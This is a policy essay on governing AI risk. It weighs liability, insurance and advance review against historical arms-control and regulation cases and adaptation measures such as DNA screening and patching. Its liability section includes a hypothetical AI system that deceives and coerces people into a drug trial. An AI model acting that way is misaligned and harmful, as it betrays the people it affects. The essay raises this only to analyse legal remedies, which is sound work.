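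Families could sue in both countries, but the threat of lawsuits had not kept the drug off the West German market. The criminal trial of Grünenthal's managers ended in 1970 without a verdict, and the company agreed to pay 100 million marks in compensation. The money helped survivors but could not undo their injuries. Withdrawing the drug prevented new injuries because tablets, unlike model weights, run out and cannot be copied.

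Kelsey could refuse to approve thalidomide because the company had failed to show it was safe, without having to predict that it would injure unborn children. This partly answers the objection that control in advance requires foresight, although a regulator that demands proof will delay some safe products.

In October 1962, Congress passed the Kefauver–Harris Amendment, which required companies to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, tightened the rules for trials, and ended automatic approval when the government missed a deadline. OpenAI's 2026 proposal would create a rule for AI like the one Congress ended, since a developer could release its model if CAISI ran out of time. But the economist Sam Peltzman calculated in 1973 that the number of new drugs had fallen by more than half since the amendment, and that patients had lost more than they gained from it.

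### The case for liability

The strongest reason to prefer liability is that the government does not have to predict the danger. As *Corrective Taxation versus Liability* (Shavell, 2011) explains, a government that taxes a risky activity must first estimate the expected harm, but under liability the injurer pays for whatever harm occurs. This avoids the half of Collingridge's dilemma that concerns predicting a technology's harms early. Nobody needs to know in 2026 which skill will be dangerous in 2028, as long as developers know they will have to pay for the harm it causes.

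*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) favours strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Under the more common negligence rule, it pays only if it took less care than a court considers reasonable. Courts can require more care than is usual in an industry. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) mentions a 1932 ruling that a tugboat owner was negligent for not carrying a working radio, although few owners carried one. But a court is unlikely to find a developer negligent for not using a safety method that nobody has invented. Strict liability gives developers a reason to invent one, which matters because nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI reliably safe.

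Strict liability also affects how much of a risky activity a company undertakes. Under a negligence rule, a developer that takes reasonable care doesn't pay for the accidents that still happen, so liability gives it no reason to release one risky model rather than ten. Under strict liability it pays for those accidents too, so it will release another model only if it expects the benefit to exceed the harm.

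Courts also have more information than regulators had at the start. By the time of a trial, a particular system has failed in a particular way, and both sides can call experts to explain why. But courts make mistakes, and *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* (Schwartzstein and Shleifer, 2009) argues that the resulting uncertainty can discourage useful innovation, which is a reason to set some safety standards in advance.

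Weil accepts that judges may develop the law too slowly for AI, and asks legislatures to settle the rules early. A liability law passed after an accident can compensate the victims if it applies to past events, but it cannot change what the developer did beforehand.

### Damages for near misses

Weil's answer to the problem of bankrupt companies is to punish smaller accidents that could easily have been catastrophes. He imagines an AI system that runs a drug trial and deceives and coerces people into taking part because it can't find enough volunteers. A hundred of them each suffer $100,000 of harm, $10 million in all. The court also finds that using the system carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected loss of $2 billion. It therefore awards each victim another $20 million in punitive damages, which comes to $2 billion, a sum the company can pay, unlike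 the $1 trillion it would owe after a catastrophe.

This works only if smaller accidents are likely enough to come first. Suppose the fault that might cause $100 billion of harm also has a 10 per cent chance of causing a small accident. An award of $4 billion for the small accident adds $0.4 billion to what the firm expects to pay, so the firm buys the precaution. If the chance of a small accident is only 1 per cent, an award that took all the firm's assets would add only $0.1 billion, bringing the total to $0.2 billion, and the firm would still not buy the precaution. Weil acknowledges that his scheme fails if there are no warning accidents, or if developers can cheaply prevent small accidents without reducing the chance of a large one.

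There are legal obstacles too, because US courts usually require malice or recklessness for punitive damages and are reluctant to award a large multiple of the ordinary damages. Someone would also have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that did not happen, which requires much of the forecasting that liability was supposed to avoid. Weil replies that every policy for reducing AI risk depends on such an estimate, and that a jury can at least make it after seeing a failure.

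### Compulsory insurance

Insurance can also make a developer face losses greater than its assets. Suppose the law required the firm in the example to buy cover for the first $20 billion of harm beyond its own $10 billion. Without the precaution, a fair premium would be 1 per cent of $20 billion, or $0.2 billion. Adding the $0.1 billion that the firm expects to lose itself gives $0.3 billion, which equals the cost of the precaution. If the law required any more cover, taking the precaution would be cheaper than going without it.

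But Trout thinks commercial insurers would cover one company for at most about $20 billion. Existing policies also almost always exclude acts of war, nuclear harm and failures of critical infrastructure, and these exclusions could apply to many of the worst AI disasters. Trout therefore proposes that the law require insurance specifically for catastrophes, preferably from a mutual, an insurer that the AI developers would own together. Members would have a reason to inspect one another because they would all pay for any member's accident.

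Trout and colleagues add catastrophe bonds, whose buyers lose money if a disaster occurs, and a government guarantee for the largest losses. American nuclear power has a similar arrangement under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Ordinary insurers pay roughly the first $500 million after an accident, the nuclear industry shares the next $13 billion or so, and the government takes responsibility beyond that. Weil thinks this is the wrong model for AI because it ensures that victims receive some money but relieves companies of the extreme losses that most need preventing.

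All such schemes reduce danger only if the insurer can tell careful firms from careless ones. If every firm pays the same premium, the precaution still saves the firm in the example only the $0.1 billion of its own money at risk. Lorica doubts that anyone can price AI risks with so little historical data, or easily divide the blame between a model's developer and the company that uses it. Trout and colleagues agree that past claims will be a poor guide, because AI changes faster than the records accumulate. They propose that insurers test the models directly, much as insurers already pay experts to try to break into a client's computers. Trout works for a company that sells AI insurance, but the method is plausible for common failures. For a catastrophe that has never happened, an insurer would have the same gaps in its testing as a government reviewer.

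Weil would require more insurance for models with more dangerous capabilities, and would forbid developers from deploying a model if they could neither buy the insurance nor show that they had enough money of their own. He recognises that this is partly regulation in advance. The insurer would in effect review the model before deployment, so the requirement would have to be in place by then, as with any other such review.

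## Historical cases: atomic bombs, multiple warheads, encryption and blinding lasers

Thalidomide supports the case for review in advance, but nobody can copy a drug like a file or use it to threaten a rival country. Four other technologies resemble AI more closely in at least one of these ways. Governments failed to agree on early limits for atomic bombs and for missiles with several warheads. The United States spent years trying to slow the spread of strong encryption, an effort that many people think was wrong from the start. Governments did, however, ban the use of blinding lasers before armies came to rely on them.

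For each technology, this section covers which event was irreversible, what control had been proposed before it, why that control failed or succeeded, and what later control still achieved. Only some of the cases support acting early.

### Atomic bombs

On 11 June 1945, five weeks before the first atomic test, seven scientists at the American bomb project's Chicago laboratory warned the government that without an international agreement, an arms race would begin in earnest "not later than the morning after our first demonstration" of the weapon (*The Franck Report*; Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945). They expected other countries to need three or four years to overcome the American head start. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after the bombing of Hiroshima.

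On this view, the irreversible event was showing the world that a bomb worked. Secrecy could not prevent a race for long, because Soviet scientists had understood the basic physics by 1940. The United States could not buy up all the uranium either, since the Soviet Union covered a fifth of the world's land and almost certainly had some of its own. Franck and colleagues recommended that the United States first demonstrate the bomb to representatives of the United Nations, in a desert or on a barren island, and offer to give it up. An international board could then ration uranium ore so that no country had enough for bombs. Rationing would also rule out nuclear power, so they suggested an alternative that required more trust, in which countries could mine freely but inspectors would account for every pound of uranium.

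The Franck Report also argued that if an agreement was unlikely, even a demonstration should wait, because rivals who were unsure that a bomb was possible would start later and try less hard. But on 1 June a government committee had already recommended using the bomb against Japan without warning, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017).

The most detailed plan for control came after the war, when Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) wrote *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, usually called *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, for the State Department. They thought the arms race had already begun and wanted a plan before it went too far to stop. They argued that a treaty that only banned bombs would fail, because a reactor that produces power can also produce plutonium, and inspectors could not reliably prevent a country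 from diverting it.

The consultants proposed that an international authority own the uranium mines, the plants that make bomb-grade material and the reactors that make plutonium. Anyone else who opened a mine would be committing a violation, and inspectors would not have to prove intent. The limit on unregistered AI chips in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty follows the same logic. The authority would also do its own research, because inspectors who knew less than the people they inspected would miss new dangers. Part of the plan relied on diluting nuclear fuel to make it useless for weapons, but Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) note in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that this is not technically possible.

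In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, a financier representing the United States, presented a tougher version to the United Nations. *The Baruch Plan* (1946) called for swift punishment of violators and barred countries from using their Security Council vetoes to protect them. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the control system was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, with countries first banning atomic weapons and destroying them within three months. The veto would remain. In December the UN's Atomic Energy Commission backed Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the Soviet Union could veto the plan in the Security Council.

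The US and the Soviet Union each wanted the other to give up its advantage first. Baruch's plan began with a survey of uranium deposits, including Soviet ones. Henry Wallace, the US commerce secretary, complained that the Soviets had only two cards, their scientific progress and their uranium, and that the US was asking to see both before deciding whether to keep playing. Zaidi and Dafoe see a deeper obstacle in that any inspections thorough enough to reassure the US would have looked to Soviet leaders like a threat to their country's survival.

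It is also doubtful that either government wanted a deal. Stalin had launched a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which presents documents from his files. The documents show that the formal Soviet position became more flexible. In November 1946 Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international inspection, after a scientific adviser had warned that the Soviet delegation seemed to oppose all verification. But forty years later Gromyko was certain that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb. A recollection that late may be unreliable, but it fits what Stalin was doing at the time. Many American officials expected their monopoly to last for years, and by mid-1946 the administration was negotiating mainly for propaganda.

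The Soviet test of 1949 made an agreement harder to reach, because two countries would now have had to disarm. *you need to know about the baruch plan*, an essay on LessWrong, treats the test as the event that ended the chance for a central authority, but Zaidi and Dafoe judge that the plan's failure had more than enough causes. In 1944, before anyone had a bomb, the physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to approach the Soviets, but he persuaded neither. An earlier version of Baruch's plan would probably have failed for the same reasons.

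The world's nuclear arsenals grew from fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognized that five countries had nuclear weapons and was meant to stop the rest from acquiring them. Members without nuclear weapons promise not to get any and let the International Atomic Energy Agency check their use of nuclear material. This is a weaker form of the 1946 idea, since countries own their reactors while inspectors track the fuel.

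In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them before joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. The treaty is not the only reason the number stayed low, because some countries relied on American protection and others never wanted a bomb. But even if it stopped only a few countries, it did so after the event that the scientists in Chicago had most wanted to prevent.

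In one respect, agreement also became easier with time. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In one of them, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the treaty became possible only once the superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to keep the bomb from everyone else. They did not have this common interest in 1946.

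### Missiles with several warheads

In the 1960s American engineers developed a missile that could release several nuclear warheads and aim each at a different target. They called the warheads multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles, or MIRVs. The US government wanted them partly to overwhelm the missile defences that the Soviet Union was building around Moscow.

MIRVs made it more tempting to strike first. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles in underground silos, and an attacker needs two warheads to be confident of destroying one silo. With one warhead per missile, the attacker would need 2,000 missiles to destroy the enemy's 1,000, twice as many as it has. With three warheads per missile, it would need only 667 and would have 333 left. In a crisis, each side would fear losing its missiles if it waited.

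Officials foresaw this, so the case does not fit the half of Collingridge's dilemma about the difficulty of predicting a technology's effects early on. In 1969 the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency calculated that 400 large Soviet missiles with eight warheads each could deliver 3,200 warheads, about three for every American land-based missile.

The deadline for banning multiple warheads was the completion of testing, which came before most of the missiles were in their silos. *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger, 2016) explains that satellites and radar could probably detect test flights. Once a country had tested the system enough to rely on it, however, nobody could tell from a distance how many warheads a missile carried. Inspectors would have had to look inside, which the Soviet Union would not allow.

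State Department experts proposed a ban on testing new weapons in January 1967. The US military resisted, and the chiefs of staff approved a position for talks with the Soviet Union only after the first test of a missile with multiple independently targeted warheads (MIRVs), on 16 August 1968. Days later the Soviet Union and its allies invaded Czechoslovakia, and the talks did not take place. President Nixon's administration did not begin exploratory talks until November 1969. By June of that year the United States had flown seven tests of MIRVs on its main land-based missile and planned 21 more over the following year.

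Gerard Smith, who led the American delegation, wanted both countries to stop where they were. He warned that leaving some weapons out of an agreement would "divert the arms race into the permitted channels". Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger saw MIRVs as a way to regain superiority, and Nixon forbade Smith to propose this. But the Senate had voted 72 to 6 for a suspension, so the White House needed to offer some kind of ban. In April 1970 the two governments made the following proposals.

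| | Testing | Production | Deployment | On-site inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American proposal | Banned | Allowed | Banned | Required |
| Soviet proposal | Allowed | Banned | Banned | None |

Each side's proposal would have left it free to do what it needed. The American proposal would have let the United States keep making a weapon it had already tested, while preventing the Soviet Union from testing one at all. The Soviet proposal would have let the Soviet Union catch up in testing, and the United States could not have checked whether the Soviets were also producing the warheads.

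The administration's account, *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), blamed the Soviets for rejecting a ban that inspectors could have verified. Kieninger concludes from American records that Kissinger added the demand for inspections to make sure the Soviets would refuse. A member of the American delegation told the broadcaster WGBH that the negotiators had asked to add a ban on production and Washington had said no. Senior Soviet officials told him they believed their government would have accepted a ban on testing, even though it would have left the United States ahead.

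Nobody knows whether they were right, and officials who favour an agreement may be too optimistic about what their leaders would sign. The refusal to let the delegation try is stronger evidence, because it shows that the White House did not want to find out. Smith's warning came true. The SALT I agreement of May 1972 limited the number of missiles but not MIRVs or the total number of warheads. A separate treaty limited missile defences to a few sites. This removed much of the original reason for MIRVs, but the United States kept deploying them.

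The Soviet Union began deploying its own multiple warheads (MIRVs) in 1974 and added about 500 warheads a year to its land-based missiles. That December, Kissinger told reporters he wished he had thought through "the implications of a MIRVed world" more carefully in 1969 and 1970, according to Arms Control Wonk's *MIRVs and Remorse, Sort Of* (2009). A decade later he was calling for MIRVs to be removed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kissinger the Revisionist*.

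Later agreements reversed part of the damage. In the 1991 START treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union let inspectors visit missile bases and count warheads. The testing deadline had existed only because Moscow refused such visits, so once it accepted them, it was again possible to limit warheads that nobody could see from space. A second treaty, signed in 1993, would have removed MIRVs from all land-based missiles, but it never entered into force. Russia abandoned it in 2002, a day after the United States left the treaty on missile defences. The United States still reduced its land-based missiles to one warhead each by 2014.

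Those gains lasted only as long as both governments wanted them. The last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons expired in February 2026, leaving the two countries without binding limits for the first time in more than fifty years (GW Regulatory Studies Center, *Skynet Isn't Sci-Fi*, 2026). Meanwhile, China has deployed MIRVs and India has tested them.

### Encryption software

The American programmer Phil Zimmermann wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a program that let ordinary people encrypt their email, and released it for free in June 1991. He hurried because the Senate was considering a bill urging communications companies to ensure the government could read their customers' messages. Others soon posted the program on the internet, and people abroad had copies within days.

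The United States treated strong encryption as a weapon and required a licence to export it. In 1993 customs investigators opened a criminal inquiry into whether Zimmermann had broken this rule. The inquiry ended in January 1996 without charges or an explanation. It could have frightened other programmers, but it could not remove the copies of his software that people already had.

The irreversible event may have come much earlier, when academic researchers published public-key cryptography, the method behind PGP, in the late 1970s. This method lets two people exchange secret messages without first meeting to agree on a key. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, had wanted to review such papers before publication. In 1981 a committee of academics and officials recommended voluntary review, and some researchers took part, but the central ideas had already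 been in print for several years.

Zimmermann's program was not essential to what followed. Its first version used a weak cipher of his own design. In 1992, a team that included programmers in Europe and New Zealand produced the much stronger second version, which used a Swiss cipher. Export rules could not keep a method inside the United States when foreigners could read the same papers and write their own software.

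The rules did affect ordinary commercial products. For most of the 1990s, American companies could generally export software with keys only 40 bits long, which allows about a trillion possible keys. In January 1997 a graduate student in California used about 250 computers to find a 40-bit key in three and a half hours. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so a 56-bit key would have taken the same computers about 26 years. The following year, campaigners spent less than $250,000 building a special machine that found a 56-bit key in under three days.

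The government also tried to preserve its access to encrypted communications within the country. In 1993 it proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls while government agencies held a copy of each key. The next year, a researcher showed that users could get around the agencies' access, and hardly anyone bought the chip. In January 2000, new rules let companies export consumer encryption of any strength to most countries after a single review. By then encryption was entrenched because online shops and banks depended on it.

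Many experts think that even timely control of encryption would have been harmful, because the encryption that hides a criminal's messages also protects bank accounts, medical records and dissidents. A committee of the US National Research Council concluded in 1996 that the advantages of wider use of encryption outweighed the disadvantages. The export rules were still putting people at risk in 2015, fifteen years after they were relaxed. Researchers found that year that attackers could trick many websites into using the weak keys of the 1990s, because programmers had never removed them.

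The police see it differently, because encryption prevents them from reading some evidence even with a court order. They have had more success against particular criminals and services than against the software. In 2020 French and Dutch investigators broke into EncroChat, an encrypted phone service popular with drug traffickers. By 2023 the operation had led to more than 6,500 arrests. This kind of enforcement was possible even though no one had stopped PGP.

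### Blinding lasers

Armies have used lasers since the 1960s and 1970s to measure distances and guide bombs, and some of these lasers can damage people's eyes. By the 1980s several countries were considering weapons that would damage eyes on purpose. Sweden and Switzerland asked for a ban in 1986, and the International Committee of the Red Cross then brought together doctors, lawyers and weapons experts to study the weapons' likely effects.

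The ban on blinding lasers came only just in time. In 1995 a Chinese company was offering a portable blinding laser at arms fairs, and the US Army was preparing to buy one that soldiers could mount on a rifle. The United States had opposed a ban for years but relented that September, after pressure from human rights groups, veterans and members of Congress. On 13 October 1995 a conference in Vienna adopted a protocol that forbids using lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness or transferring them to anyone else. The Army cancelled its weapon the same month. More than 100 countries have since joined the protocol, and no army is known to have used such weapons widely.

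The victim's injury is irreversible. Adoption would also have been irreversible for governments once armies had bought blinding lasers in large numbers, trained soldiers to use them and begun to fear facing an enemy without having them. The protocol did not have to come before the capability itself. It has no inspectors, does not forbid countries to develop or keep the weapons, and makes an exception for blindness that other military lasers cause by accident. Armies can still buy lasers that dazzle people temporarily.

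These gaps help to explain why the protocol succeeded. Blinding lasers offered soldiers little that rifles and other weapons did not, and governments had to consider that their own troops might come home blind. Under the protocol, governments could keep the lasers they valued and did not have to let foreign inspectors onto their bases. The protocol shows that an early ban can last, but it was far easier to agree on than a ban on atomic bombs would have been.

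### Late control and unwanted control

A control comes too late if governments would have adopted it, and it would have worked, had someone proposed it sooner. It is unwanted if the parties who must agree to it would have refused at any time. The four cases differ more in whether controls were late or unwanted than in how early someone gave a warning.

| Technology | Time available | Who stood in the way |
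|---|---|---|
| Atomic bombs | Four years between the first American and Soviet tests | The Soviet government, and in practice the American one |
| MIRVs | At least a year and a half after the first proposal to ban tests | The US military, then the White House; the Soviet position is uncertain |
| Encryption | Little, because researchers published the method before reviews began | Researchers, companies and users |
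| Blinding lasers | Nine years from the first proposal to the ban | Mainly the United States, until September 1995 |

MIRVs are the best example of a missed deadline. The harm was foreseeable, a ban could be verified for a limited time, and many officials in the country that was ahead in developing MIRVs wanted a ban. But the president knew about the deadline and chose to let it pass. A study explaining the danger a year earlier would have helped only if it had changed his mind or led his predecessor to act.

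The value of acting early therefore depends on how likely the parties are to agree. Suppose an early agreement has an 80 per cent chance of working and a late one only 20 per cent. If the parties have a 50 per cent chance of agreeing at either time, acting early raises the overall chance of success from 10 to 40 per cent. If they have only a 5 per cent chance, acting early raises it from 1 to 4 per cent.

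Governments can also become more willing to agree over time. Suppose the chance of agreement is 5 per cent now and 50 per cent in ten years, but an agreement would work 80 per cent of the time now and only 20 per cent then. An attempt today would succeed 4 per cent of the time and a later one 10 per cent. The Non-Proliferation Treaty resembles the later attempt, since it was less ambitious than Baruch's plan but had the superpowers' support. A government can make both attempts, unless a failed first attempt increases distrust. But the harm done in those ten years still counts, and the later agreement may, like the treaty, leave the most dangerous arsenals in place.

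### How the choice of cases shapes the lesson

Histories of technology written for policymakers tend to focus on memorable failures. *Skynet Isn't Sci-Fi* describes a computer worm that disrupted the internet in 1988, the slow response to COVID-19, the birth of gene-edited babies in 2018 and the Baruch Plan. In each example, authorities failed to notice a danger or to act on it. The GW Regulatory Studies Center concludes that governments should build institutions that can recognise thresholds in AI before a crisis. That may be good advice, but a list of failures can't show how often slow institutions cause disasters.

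Suppose, for example, that 20 out of 100 technologies had strict early controls and 80 did not, and that a tenth of each group ended in disaster. A historian who studied only the ten disasters would find that eight had lacked early controls. This would look like strong evidence for acting early, even though the controls had made no difference. To discover that, the historian would also have to study the 90 technologies that caused no disaster, which few people write about.

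The four cases here are not a representative sample. Nuclear weapons and MIRVs are famous because early control failed, and blinding lasers because it succeeded. Other cases show that early agreements can fail and late ones can work. In 1899 several European governments agreed not to use shells whose only purpose was to spread poison gas, years before any army had used gas on a large scale. Both sides used it in the First World War. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 came much later and led to the destruction of every declared stockpile. Countries also phased out ozone-depleting chemicals after those chemicals were in wide use.

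Early bans may also look more effective than they are because governments accept them most readily for weapons they don't much want. If armies had little use for blinding lasers, they might have bought few of them even without the protocol. The Chinese company's sales effort and the US Army's plans suggest that some armies would have bought them, so the protocol probably made a difference, but I can't say how large.

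Zaidi and Dafoe acknowledge that the early nuclear age is a single case, and that one large shock could have changed its outcome. They advise readers to learn from how people formed their beliefs and made decisions rather than from the outcome alone. On this approach, the most useful evidence from the MIRV talks is that flight tests were visible but warheads inside a missile were not, which would have been true whatever Nixon had decided.

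### What carries over to AI

Model weights are more like PGP than like bombs. A country with a complete atomic bomb design still needed uranium or plutonium, but someone who downloads a model needs only enough chips to run it. Hatz cites Sastry and colleagues, who argue that publishing weights has no direct nuclear parallel and could undermine controls on hardware. After weights are published, governments can still pursue both the people who use a model for crimes and the services that help them, as they did with encryption.

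Chips are more like uranium, but they are easier to control in one way, because only a handful of companies can make the most advanced ones. The scientists in Chicago thought uranium deposits were too widespread for anyone to monopolize. However, chips do not give off radiation, so hidden ones are harder to find, and millions of businesses have harmless reasons to want computing power. In 1946 hardly anyone depended on atomic energy, so the consultants could propose an international monopoly without closing down an industry. AI companies already serve much of the economy, and they are mostly private, unlike the state laboratories of the 1940s.

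Rivalry between the leading countries is the feature of these cases that carries over most directly to AI. An AI agreement that required the trailing country to reveal its progress first, and let the leader keep its best models until the end, would repeat the sequence that Moscow refused in 1946. According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues warn that rivals will not regard a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's lead. A ban can also fail over which activity it still allows, as the 1970 talks showed. If one developer has finished training a dangerous model and another has not, a ban on new training alone favours the first, while a ban on use alone lets the second catch up.

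The common interest behind the Non-Proliferation Treaty may be harder to find for AI. Once a country can survive an attack and still destroy its enemy, more bombs add little to its security, but Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which a better AI system would stop being worth having. People in 1945 had seen photographs of two ruined cities, while many of the worst dangers of AI are still predictions that experts dispute. Without a shared sense of danger or a point at which both sides feel they have enough, waiting for governments to become more willing to cooperate is riskier than it was with nuclear weapons.

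Narrow bans like the one on blinding lasers are more promising for uses of AI that hardly any government wants. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both countries could accept this without inspections because neither was eager to hand over the decision. They would find it much harder to give up models that speed up research or find flaws in a rival's computers.

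In 1969 the American and Soviet governments could have checked a ban on MIRV tests with their existing satellites and radar. AI developers test their models indoors, on machines that look the same from outside whatever they are running. Two governments that wanted to stop each other from developing a particular AI capability would therefore have to accept inspectors or monitoring devices first. The Soviet Union refused to accept either for MIRVs until long after both sides had deployed the warheads.

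## Measures that keep or gain value after a capability exists

Rival governments can protect their own hospitals, laboratories and computers without a treaty, even if they refuse each other's inspectors. Many of these protections work even if a dangerous model already exists, so some AI measures can reasonably wait.

The strongest argument for waiting starts from governments' limited capacity. If officials treat every measure as an emergency, the few with a real deadline get too little attention. Controls on training and release mostly delay the spread of a capability, because others eventually build or download an equivalent model. Measures aimed at the harm itself keep working after that, and a government that writes them later has better evidence and probably more public support.

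### Adapting to a capability

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, call such measures adaptation, meaning anything that reduces the harm from a capability without changing who has it. They compare it to adaptation in climate policy, which limits the damage from warming rather than cutting emissions.

They describe harm as a chain of events in which someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, the use does some initial harm, and wider damage follows. Controls on training and release act on development and spread. Adaptation acts later, in one of three ways.

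| Form of adaptation | Against an engineered virus | Against a cyberattack |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding dangerous use | Suppliers refuse suspicious orders for DNA | Police pursue and arrest hackers |
| Defending against it | Vaccines and masks prevent infections | Operators repair flaws before attackers arrive |
| Remedying the harm | Hospitals treat the sick | Backups restore lost data |

Penalties count as avoidance too, because of their deterrent effect.

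Bernardi and colleagues expect controls on models to become less practical as training gets cheaper and more developers can do it. Cheaper training also makes compute thresholds less effective. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computation than GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020. Restricting models can also block good uses, since knowledge of viruses helps people cure diseases as well as cause them. Bernardi and colleagues still want controls on models alongside adaptation measures, partly because a gradual release gives society time to adapt.

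### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

An AI model can explain how to make a virus, but it can't supply the material. Researchers usually buy the genetic code as synthetic DNA from companies that make it to order. A company that screens its orders compares each one with a list of dangerous sequences and checks the customer's identity before shipping. Someone who has downloaded a model and removed its safeguards still has to get past these checks.

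*How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), from the think tank Institute for Progress, compares synthetic DNA with more than 200 other points where governments or companies could intervene, and finds none as promising. Almost every way of engineering a pandemic virus requires synthetic DNA, and an order shows what the customer wants to make. Only about 200 companies make gene-length DNA, and about 70 per cent of them are in the United States, China and the EU.

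An example with invented numbers shows how better models make DNA screening more valuable. Suppose ten people a year try to make a dangerous virus, and one in a hundred has the skill to succeed once the DNA arrives. Screening that stops 80 per cent of attempts prevents 0.08 attacks a year. If a downloadable model raises the share with enough skill to one in ten, the same screening prevents 0.8. But the attacks that get through also increase tenfold, from 0.02 to 0.2 a year. Screening gains value because the danger has grown, so the gain does not justify letting the skill spread.

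In IFP's model of an attacker's choices, raising the share of companies that screen orders from 10 to 20 per cent adds almost no protection, because the attacker can easily order from a company that doesn't screen. Protection improves quickly once the share passes 50 or 60 per cent. IFP wants more than 80 per cent of companies to screen orders by 2030, and 90 per cent of companies to recognise dangerous orders in realistic tests.

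If 80 per cent of companies screen and their checks work 90 per cent of the time, an attacker who picks a company at random has a 28 per cent chance of getting the order through. If the attacker can try up to five companies, the chance rises to 81 per cent. If the first refusal leads to an arrest, the chance stays at 28 per cent, so companies need to report suspicious orders as well as refuse them. IFP also wants to keep attackers from knowing which companies screen.

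Current practice falls well short of this. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* describes a 2024 test in which 36 of 38 companies were willing to supply DNA from which someone could have reconstructed the 1918 influenza virus. The industry's screening association called the test misleading because the companies knew the orders came from people connected with prominent laboratories. *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only a small fraction of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide have publicly identifiable screening, though others may screen without saying so.

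On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy requiring researchers with federal life-sciences funding to buy DNA only from certified suppliers. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that these suppliers must check every order of 50 or more bases, the units of genetic code, with a government-verified screening program. Researchers who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. Privately funded laboratories and individuals are exempt, although bills in both houses of Congress could extend screening to them.

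The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed a letter calling for a law requiring screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). They have an interest in a safeguard that other companies would operate, but leaders of American DNA manufacturers also signed. Manufacturers that already screen would gain from a law that made their competitors bear the same cost.

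Screening has gaps that a law would not close. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University, quoted in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), points out that people can also alter DNA without having it made from scratch. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) warns that AI tools could design sequences that evade list-based checks. Screening would then lose some of its value just as models made it more necessary. IFP considers this less urgent for now, because an attacker can still order from a company that doesn't screen.

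### Installing software fixes faster

Faster patching, meaning quicker installation of software fixes, also protects people whichever model an attacker uses.

In July 2026 a security company used an OpenAI model to find a flaw in WordPress, the software behind hundreds of millions of websites. Searchlight Cyber's *wp2shell* (2026) reports that this cost about $25 and took roughly ten hours. WordPress released a patch on 17 July, and attackers began using the flaw about 90 minutes later, according to UT Austin RSOC's *Ninety minutes from patch to attack* (2026).

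Most organisations are far slower. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026) reports a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers are known to exploit. If organisations install a patch at a steady rate, the share still unprotected when attacks begin is as follows.

| Time until half have installed the patch | Attacks begin after 90 minutes | After 4 days | After 30 days |
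|---|---|---|---|
| 87 days | Almost 100 per cent | 97 per cent | 79 per cent |
| 7 days | 99 per cent | 67 per cent | 5 per cent |
| 1 day | 96 per cent | 6 per cent | Almost 0 |
| 1 hour | 35 per cent | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |

The value of faster patching depends on whether defenders can get close to the attackers' speed. Cutting the median time to patch from 87 days to a week helps a lot against attackers who need a month, but hardly at all against those who need 90 minutes. Against the fastest attackers, defenders need automatic updates. WordPress pushed its July patch to every site that had them switched on, according to Pantheon's *The AI Exploitation Era*.

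Automatic updates can themselves cause failures. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. A hospital has good reason to test an update before installing it on the machines that keep patients alive, even though testing leaves those machines exposed to attack for longer.

Patching can still protect organisations when anyone can run the model used to attack them. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026) describes an attack in late August 2026 in which one person directed a few hundred AI agents, running on a cheap open-weight model, at print-management software used by schools and offices. The agents exploited two flaws that had become public four days earlier and broke into 395 organisations in 48 countries. The model's developer could not have withdrawn the attacker's copy, but organisations that closed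 both flaws within those four days would have been safe from this method.

Some evidence suggests that AI has helped defenders more than attackers so far. As of July, attackers had exploited only 1 per cent of the flaws that AI had discovered (Poireault, 2026, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*). That figure predates the attack on the printing software and does not measure how often attackers use AI to exploit flaws that people found.

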